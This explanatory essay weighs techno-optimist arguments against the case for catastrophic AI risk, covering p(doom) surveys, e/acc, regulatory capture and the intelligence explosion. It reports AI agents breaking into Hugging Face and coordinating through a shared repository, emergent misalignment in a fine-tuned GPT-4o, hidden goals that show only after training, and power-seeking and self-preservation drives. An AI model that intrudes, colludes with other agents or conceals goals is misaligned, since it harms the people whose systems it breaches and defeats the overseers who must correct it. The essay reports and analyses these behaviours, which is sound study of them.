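# Techno-optimism, warnings of AI danger, and how to argue between them

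## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress, if largely unrestricted, is the main source of human welfare and solves more problems than it creates. Techno-optimists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do far more good than harm, as they think earlier technologies did, and they believe that if AI is slowed down, people will die who could have been saved. The danger case is the argument that advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, unless people act to prevent it.

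Few people on either side doubt that AI systems will go wrong, but they disagree over whether there will be a chance to correct the faults. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects that people would see an existential threat approaching and have time to change course, because the change would not come suddenly (SBS News, *인공지능 전쟁에 참전한 세력들 모두가 추구하는 그것*). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Engineers made aircraft safer by studying each crash. They can do the same with AI if Brooks is right, but on Christiano's view the first serious failure might be irreversible, and nobody could use its lessons.

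### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some writers define it more broadly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), for example, defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. By that definition, a system that faithfully helped a terrorist would be badly misaligned, even though it would count as aligned in the narrower sense.

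An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often group together: the death of every human being, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future but may still live in comfort. By these definitions, a disaster could kill an enormous number of people without being existential, provided the survivors could rebuild and remained in charge of their affairs.

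P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Researchers, policymakers and executives now use the term seriously, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), although there is no standard method for calculating the probability. Field cites estimates ranging from 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

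### Why two p(doom) figures often cannot be compared

Those two are plainly far apart, but most other pairs are harder to compare because the speakers may have different events in mind. At least four different claims circulating in 2026 used the figure of 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave it in a BBC interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. It was also the median answer in a survey of researchers by the group AI Impacts, summarised in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). An expert panel reached the same median in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and more than 270 experts arrived at the figure in a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

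| Whose 10 percent | The event | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated | International Business Times |
| AI Impacts survey (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date | None stated | Portfolio |
| Expert panel (median) | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years | By 2100 | AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
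| MIT AI Risk Initiative experts | More than a million deaths, or over $100 billion lost | Next five years | No further safeguards | NDTV |

Some of these claims imply others. Anyone who gives a 10 percent chance to AI killing everybody within a decade must give at least 10 percent to the outcome in the AI Impacts question, which covers extinction at any date as well as disempowerment. The reverse does not follow. The event in the MIT report could happen without any deaths.

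A single group's estimates also differ widely depending on the event it is asked about. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 5 percent if AI progress is rapid and 1 percent if it is slow.

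Estimates of the risk also depend on what the speaker assumes about prevention. Someone who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not if nobody tries to prevent it may give a much lower overall figure because they expect people to try. This difference may have affected the results when the organisers of a Harvard event polled their audience with a question adapted from one that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. The researchers' median was 5 percent, while the audience's fell in the 40–60 percent band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely reasons for the gap, including an audience that had chosen to attend, two years of AI progress between the polls, and the word "unimpeded", which the organisers had added to the question.

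Surveys of researchers also have problems. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, and about one in ten people replied. The mean answer, 18.3 percent, was well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. Portfolio also notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down an invitation to an earlier round because he thought its questions took an existential-risk perspective for granted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the charge that wording drives the result by pointing out that four versions of the question in 2023 produced similar medians, three of 5 percent and one of 10 percent. This is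 decent evidence that small changes of wording matter little, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, which applies to all four versions. Hinton himself told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk.

A p(doom) figure is therefore of little use without its event, its period and its assumptions.

### How the camps formed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider readership in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. At the time, people had hardly begun to take sides. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people were concerned, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. The median respondent to their survey gave even odds that "high-level machine intelligence"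 would arrive around 2040–2050.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 brought the specialists' debate about AI danger to the public. The computer scientists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio led the warnings of the following months. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems, and thousands signed it. That May, some of the people building the technology joined the warnings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

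In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied to warnings of AI danger with "Why AI Will Save the World" and then "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. He became a prominent advocate of views already held in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and whose members want AI developed as fast as possible.

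For most of the two years before autumn 2026, the people predicting catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument as attention moved to AI's economic promise and economic risks, according to a Bloomberg analysis carried in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Then, on September 8, weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from its rival Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction through AI within ten years above 10 percent, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing development worldwide. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him, but President Trump refused, according to The New York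 Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) summarises Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as calling the talk of extinction nonsense. By November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) had reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

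### More than two camps

News organizations responded to the dispute by publishing guides to its participants. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, divides them into three groups: "doomers" such as Amodei, Hinton and Yudkowsky; accelerationists such as Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks; and a cautious middle group of large companies, including Google and Microsoft, that talk about safety while working to keep regulation light.

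*The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a piece by the American public broadcaster NPR that appeared on Texas Public Radio, divides the participants more finely. It distinguishes effective accelerationists from a "tech right" that shares their dislike of regulation but cares above all about American dominance over China. On the cautious side, it separates "safetyists", researchers and campaigners who publicly call for regulation, from effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much of the safety research. A populist right, whose best-known figure is the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, worries about jobs, children, religion and the power of technology companies. The AI ethics camp, represented by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wants attention on harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring systems and mass surveillance, and some of its members regard talk of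 extinction as a distraction.

The remaining camp in NPR's account treats AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Their view is not a midpoint between hope and fear. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. They disagree with the scenario's premises, so compromising on its dates would satisfy neither side.

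Alliances cut across all of these groups. Bannon appeared with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference in September 2026. Both demanded restrictions on AI, although Sanders wanted a treaty with China and Bannon wanted to end all Chinese access to American AI.

The popular labels "doomer" and "booster" add to the confusion because mostly opponents use them, often with a charge of bad faith. Accelerationists accuse "doomers" of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Their critics can answer that accelerationists profit from AI's success. Both motives may be real, but neither is evidence about whether the technology is dangerous.

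### Three questions that the labels run together

Calling someone a "doomer" or a "booster" means guessing at three of their opinions at once: how capable AI will become, how dangerous it will be, and what people should do about it. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others.

Andreessen expects AI to transform human life for the better and considers fears of existential risk overblown. He offers no p(doom), but his position implies one close to zero. Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades, because many bottlenecks delay a more capable system's effects on the world. Yet in Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he rejected the label of sceptic, said that policymakers should take AI seriously, and described his long record of advising them. He expects slower change than Andreessen does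 but asks more of government. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Kapoor oppose drastic measures and favour resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

A person's view of the danger also doesn't determine which policy they favor. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes that Altman, Amodei and Musk had all given p(doom) estimates of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews while their companies kept developing AI. Critics call this hypocrisy, but a person might also act this way because he thinks somebody will build the technology anyway and trusts himself more than his rivals.

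Researchers' forecasts of AI capability depend on what they are asked to predict. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098.

In practice, people's answers tend to be correlated. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and to want advanced AI sooner. Those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop drives for self-preservation, and they gave safety research a higher priority. The sample was small, with a response rate of around 10 percent, and most of its safety researchers came from a fellowship programme Field belonged to, so the exact proportions are not very reliable.

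The clusters were also loose. In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both. These opinions are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

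### Acting before the evidence exists

Most disputes about technology end when enough evidence comes in. People who accept the danger case ask for action before then, because only the catastrophe itself would prove them right beyond doubt. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book on the danger with Yudkowsky, told Scripps News that the catastrophe he means is "literally everyone on the planet dying", which would leave no one to acknowledge the proof.

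Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they come to resemble religious arguments. The objection has force, because someone who predicts danger with neither a date nor a mechanism never has to withdraw the prediction, however many years pass without a disaster. But those years do not refute the prediction either, if the danger begins only with systems more capable than any yet built. Until such systems exist, both sides largely expect useful machines that occasionally fail.

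Techno-optimists have a milder version of the same problem. If governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to identify the patients whom faster progress would have cured. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a harm that would be easier to observe. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Researchers can nonetheless gather evidence on part of the dispute now. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to catastrophe into steps, from an initial failure through its spread to the failure of every attempt to stop it or recover, and they require separate support for each. Several of these steps can be studied in existing systems, though evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. Much also depends on whether limited disasters would come first and frighten people into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute's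 forecasters disagreed about this. Some expected such disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others did not assume this would happen.

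## The techno-optimist case

Techno-optimists argue that technology lifted people out of poverty, and they see AI as the latest and most powerful way to continue that progress. Marc Andreessen, who helped create one of the first popular web browsers and now co-leads the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this case in two essays in 2023.

### Growth, markets and intelligence

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that an economy can grow only by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He credits growth with nearly everything else people value, because wealth pays for research, welfare and defence. He thinks a society that stops growing ends up fighting over what it already has.

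Andreessen wants markets to direct this growth. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that no central planner can collect it. Prices convey some of this knowledge. When a price is high, entrepreneurs see a chance to profit, enter the market and drive the price down. He therefore calls the market a "discovery machine". Nobody has to know in advance what an invention is good for, because many firms try different uses and customers keep the ones that work.

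He adds an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces, and the rest goes to everyone else. The estimate supports his claim that innovation benefits more people than its owners. But it covers only how the gains are divided, and the danger case is about harm to people who never bought the product.

AI is central to this argument because every other solution requires intelligence. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, cites research linking higher human intelligence with better health, income and learning, and he expects AI to give everyone more intelligence. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist and doctor a capable assistant. He dismisses the fear of mass unemployment as the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount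 of work. He argues that when machines raise output, prices fall, buyers spend the savings on other things, and the new demand creates jobs.

The moral argument is that if AI would find cures and prevent car crashes, delaying it will lead to deaths. In the manifesto, Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". This argument assumes that faster development brings the cures sooner, and that AI won't kill more people than it saves.

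### A tool without a will

Andreessen is confident on the second point because of his view of what AI is. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to do so, while AI is code that people write, own and control. In his words, "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and he thinks it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He calls the fear that it will decide to kill people a category error. He also calls the danger case unscientific because its supporters name no test that could prove them wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, whose politics are very different, shares this objection.

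He does accept one common fear about AI, that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. But he argues that the law already forbids nearly everything they might do with it, and that defenders can use the same tools. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI. He therefore wants large companies and startups to build as fast as they can, with no restrictions on open-source AI, which anyone may copy and modify. He also wants governments to work with companies to use AI for defence.

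The literary scholar Alan Jacobs published a copy of the essay with critical notes in the margins. He accuses Andreessen of a bait and switch, because the AI tutor is "infinitely compassionate" in the opening pages and mere code a few pages later. Andreessen could fairly answer that a program can behave patiently without feeling anything. But a program can also pursue a goal without wanting anything, as chess programs do when they beat every human player with no desire to win. So even if Andreessen is right that AI isn't alive, it doesn't follow that an AI system could never act against people.

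Jacobs also questions whether people control AI as fully as Andreessen assumes. He notes that language models had already invented court decisions and kept presenting them as real, which no designer intended. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, and his example shows only that building and owning a system doesn't guarantee control over what it does.

### Effective accelerationism

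The first two "patron saints" listed in Andreessen's manifesto are pseudonymous Twitter accounts, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Beff Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He announced e/acc (effective accelerationism) in a tweet in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism, whose members often worry about AI. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon said the founders had "decided to troll them a bit".

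The theory behind the joke is serious and rather strange. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from a hypothesis in physics that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture and use more energy. They explain life as a result of this tendency, since organisms that copy themselves consume more energy. Intelligence speeds the process up by finding patterns that help an organism get resources. Companies and states compete for resources too, and capitalism steers resources towards the useful ones, so they conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

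Their case against regulation builds on this. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. They infer that a civilization needs variety to adapt, and that central control suppresses variety while relying on models far too simple for the society it governs. They conclude that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

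Ordinary techno-optimists could accept e/acc's advice about markets but would reject its goal. Andreessen writes that the machinery of technology and capital "works for us", and he judges it by what it does for people. E/acc's founders, Jezos and bayeslord, say that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. Most techno-optimists would call it a disaster if machines peacefully replaced humanity, but under the founders' theory it could count as progress.

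Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) do not necessarily want AI to kill people. A commenter in the online discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* reports that Jezos does not expect murderous AI, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. Most people who adopt the label also don't seem to hold the full theory. One participant in *what is up with e acc* describes them as people who like new technology and expect it to lengthen and improve lives. Forum comments are weak evidence about a movement's membership, but these suggest that the label alone is a poor guide to someone's goals.

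The theory also has a familiar philosophical flaw, which is that even if physics describes where the universe is heading, that doesn't make the destination good. A contributor to *what are some good critiques of e acc effective* says that e/acc supporters reply to this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless. If that were so, there would be little need for a movement to help the process along. The physics also offers people no protection, because a process that favours whatever captures the most energy won't necessarily favour humans.

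The founders claim that many competing agents adapt better than any central authority. This economic claim does not depend on the physics, and some optimists have used it to argue that AI will remain safe.

### The argument from competition

In many accounts of AI catastrophe, a single system outgrows all the others. Optimists who see competition as a safeguard reply that there will be many systems with different owners, and that each will depend on customers who can switch to another.

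Prakash Narayanan defended this view in November 2026 on Liron Shapira's programme *Doom Debates*. He is a former investment banker who comments on AI as 8teAPi, and is a different person from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He once used the e/acc label but dropped it within a year, partly because he disliked the movement's emphasis on moving beyond humanity. He shares many of his opponents' forecasts. He expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human, but he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

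He calls AI a "multiplayer game". Even a system that improves itself needs data centers, which take time and money to build. Investors and customers pay for systems that serve them, so a system that stopped doing so would lose its funding, while its rivals would keep theirs and have time to respond. He says an AI that escaped these limits and kept feeding its own growth would be like a perpetual motion machine.

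This is a good argument against the idea that one system in one laboratory could take over within days, provided that large gains in ability require new hardware. If a system could become far more capable by improving its software on its existing machines, nobody would need to approve another data center. A system that could break into other companies' computers might also use them without paying. Part of this dispute is therefore about how much AI systems improve when their computing power stays fixed, which researchers can measure.

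The argument is weaker against dangers that involve many systems at once. Rivals restrain one another only while their interests conflict. Two companies may compete for years and then agree to fix prices, because both profit at their customers' expense. AI systems could likewise find it more useful to cooperate with one another than to compete on people's behalf. In a small example from the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared software repository and worked together on the break-in, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. These agents all belonged to one company, so the episode is poor evidence about how rival companies' systems would treat each other, but it does show that agents don't necessarily act as independent checks on one another, even when there are many of them.

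An optimist can answer that agreements among rivals tend to break down. Each member of a cartel gains by undercutting the others, and an AI system that exposed a plot might earn its owner a lot of business. This argument is strongest if the systems come from different developers, learn from different data and cannot easily communicate in secret, and weaker if most of them are copies of a few models.

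People could also lose control without any AI plotting to take it. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for human managers, so its competitors have to follow. If this continued, AI-run companies would increasingly trade with one another. Narayanan's paying customers protect humanity only as long as they are human, or at least answer to humans.

Andreessen replies that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. This is the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or do 10 repairs, while a person can write one report or do one repair. In the time it takes to do one repair, the system could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. Both therefore gain if the person does the repairs,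 the system writes the reports, and they trade.

But the principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. The system could do the repair in six minutes, so as long as buyers can get more machine time, they won't pay the person more than the price of six minutes of it. If machine time costs a dollar an hour, the person earns at most ten cents an hour. Andreessen also expects the prices of goods to fall almost to zero, which would help with anything machines can make. It would help less with land and energy, for which people would have to compete with the machines' owners. Competition among AI systems could therefore make the world very rich and still leave most people with little income or influence, unless they owned a share of the machines or could vote themselves one.

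Narayanan's figure of zero is also hard to defend even if his argument is sound. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of evidence, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. When Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face attack could change his mind, Narayanan said that he already expected much crazier things and that he completely ruled out the death of all humans. Yet his first answer in the debate had ranged from 0 percent to "maybe 5%". He also gives a 5 percent chance that all humans will have discarded their bodies for silicon ones by 2050. People who think that a mind in silicon isn't a surviving human would count that as extinction.

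### Fear, regulation and concentrated power

Optimists have a political argument that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. They say fear of AI will produce rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

Andreessen compares the AI debate to the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal drink. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right, and he cites the American banking reform that followed the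 2008 financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks became much larger.

He later said that he had encountered the same thinking in government. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his account of Biden administration officials telling him not to fund AI startups because two or three big companies would work closely with the government. This is one participant's memory of private meetings, reported in a partisan outlet.

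Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a large online audience, makes a similar case with less hostility towards his opponents. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely believe AI may cause human extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He criticizes organizations that choose whatever message alarms the public most, and large AI companies that call AI dangerous to block free open-source competitors. He compares AI to nuclear power, and argues that exaggerated fears held back nuclear plants and that millions of people died early from the air pollution other energy sources caused. The comparison gives a reason to consider the harm excessive caution can do, but it doesn't show whether present fears of AI are excessive.

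The capture argument became more prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower development while his company, Anthropic, was among the market leaders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), the investor Joe Lonsdale warned of an oligopoly even though he owns a stake in Anthropic. Self-interest doesn't easily explain his warning, since rules that favoured Anthropic would presumably make him richer.

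Then in October someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. In *AI #191*, the blogger thezvi, who takes the danger of AI seriously, found the episode troubling and described the draft as weaker than another bill, the FRONTIER Act. This only partly fits the bootlegger story, because a company hoping to crush its rivals with strict rules has little reason to promote weak ones. Rules a company drafts for itself may still suit it in other ways.

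The technology critic Dave Karpf rejects the idea that the warnings are a sales technique. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he writes that the people in the laboratories believe what they are saying, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that a race among a handful of unrestrained companies is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. He thinks rules are necessary, and that the risk of regulatory capture is a reason to keep the companies from writing them.

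Opponents of regulation have interests too. The technology journalists Masnick and Bode point out that Andreessen, who presents himself as a champion of small companies, has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026) reports that, according to a New York Times count, Andreessen's firm and its founders had given more than $115 million in the current American election cycle, more than any other disclosed donor. It also cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials call the firm before acting on anything related to AI. A former official said that the firm's chief lobbyist had an effective veto over proposed regulation, which the White House denies. If the report is accurate, an industry can capture a government to prevent rules as well as to shape them.

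How far regulation would favour incumbents depends on whom it covers. Amodei proposes rules for "all US frontier AI companies", meaning those that build the most advanced systems. Rules that applied only above a high threshold of cost or capability would spare most startups, but they would still burden an open-source project that reached the frontier. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, asks why the companies need government when they could agree not to build superintelligence. One answer is that a voluntary agreement wouldn't bind a company that refused to join. Another is that competitors who slow down together may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants a legal exemption, though Sam Altman says OpenAI can begin without one.

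### What leading optimists said in late 2026

Andreessen's message has barely changed. Spider's Web reports that on Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, he described AI as a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, an image he had used in the manifesto. When Rogan asked him to make the case for AI to the public, he stumbled and gave no example of what it would do for an ordinary person.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in August that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and a few weeks later he put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two statements can be reconciled, since a company may need to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction.

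In October Jensen Huang attacked Geoffrey Hinton's 10 percent estimate of the risk from AI. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton repeated that nobody can calculate the risk, and suggested that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid development. If Hinton is right that the risk can't be calculated, his own figure is only a judgement, but Huang's estimate of zero is harder to justify because it leaves no room for error.

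Huang is much less relaxed about ordinary failures. In Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*, he says he would accept no cybersecurity incidents and that better containment and monitoring could have prevented those seen so far. Altman, by contrast, had suggested that society might have to accept "some bad things happening" in return for much larger benefits. In Berlin on October 22, Huang called for "responsible optimism" and said that anyone who knows they are causing damage must stop at once, according to La Gazette France's *Dangers de l'IA*. His approach relies on people noticing the damage while they can still stop it. Nvidia opposes strict regulation and recommends that its customers buy its new product for confining AI agents.

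Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, combined the two positions. The Indian Express quotes him backing Amodei's proposal for independent auditors while calling for the benefits of AI to spread faster. He also wanted open-source models to thrive, so that a handful of companies could not control the technology.

In May 2025, Sacks called losing control of superintelligence a legitimate worry but said people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence. He still accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. But Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him describing his "biggest worry" as a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He blames the way one company trains its models and doesn't suggest that every advanced AI would behave like this. Even so, he is worried about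 an AI acting on its own aims, an idea Andreessen dismissed in 2023 as a category error.

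## The case that serious dangers lie ahead

The case for serious danger usually rests on a chain of claims. AI systems will keep becoming more capable. Developers can train a system to behave well, but they can't choose its goals directly. Whatever its goals are, a capable system can usually pursue them better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Competition will push companies and states to deploy such systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. If a system is powerful enough, a mistake could be permanent. The argument doesn't require AI systems to become conscious or to hate people.

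Supporters disagree about how strong this argument is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio make the weaker claim that catastrophe is likely enough to justify acting now.

### Growing ability

Prakash Narayanan argues that a runaway AI would have to wait for new data centers. Whether that is true depends on how much AI can improve using the hardware it already has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines this question. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a process in which AI takes over AI research and compresses years of progress into months or less. It cites Anthropic's figures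 showing that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match top researchers at today's running costs, one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million of them. These automated researchers would build better systems, which would do the next round of research, without waiting for new chips.

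Whether this process speeds up or fades depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. When r equals 1, each advance adds just enough research labour to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one, and progress continues at a steady pace. Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than it is now within about a year and a half.

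But an intelligence explosion could easily face other obstacles. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they do. The philosopher Toby Ord adds a mathematical objection in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finding that growth towards infinity within a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

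AI could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts less weight on sudden leaps than many earlier writers did. Slower progress would give people more time to notice and fix problems, but AI systems could still become more capable than the people overseeing them.

### Training behaviour without choosing goals

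Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well on some measure, not by writing its behaviour line by line. This process favours any internal goal that produces high-scoring behaviour, and there may be many such goals. Systems with different goals may therefore behave alike while they are being scored and differ only afterwards, just as a student who loves history and one who only wants to please the examiner may hand in the same essay.

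Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who want many other things. For example, a taste for sweet things helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, but people now satisfy it with calorie-free sweeteners. Carlsmith points out that evolution had no plan, whereas developers can deliberately steer much of what happens in training.

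In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment showing how badly such steering can go wrong. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class.

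The training had evidently taught the model more than a coding habit. Perhaps it learned to play an assistant that harms its users, and kept playing that role on other subjects. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. The 20 percent figure applies only to questions they had selected, and the effect was weaker in other models. Giving hostile answers is also much less serious than forming a hostile plan. The experiment is good evidence that training can change a model in ways nobody intended, but weak evidence that models develop secret long-term goals.

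Optimists can reply that researchers are getting better at repairing such faults, and that AI can help them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a test of this at Anthropic on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce it. An agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, saw how the model scored on several safety tests, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one more test for each failure from the agents, to check that the improvements were real.

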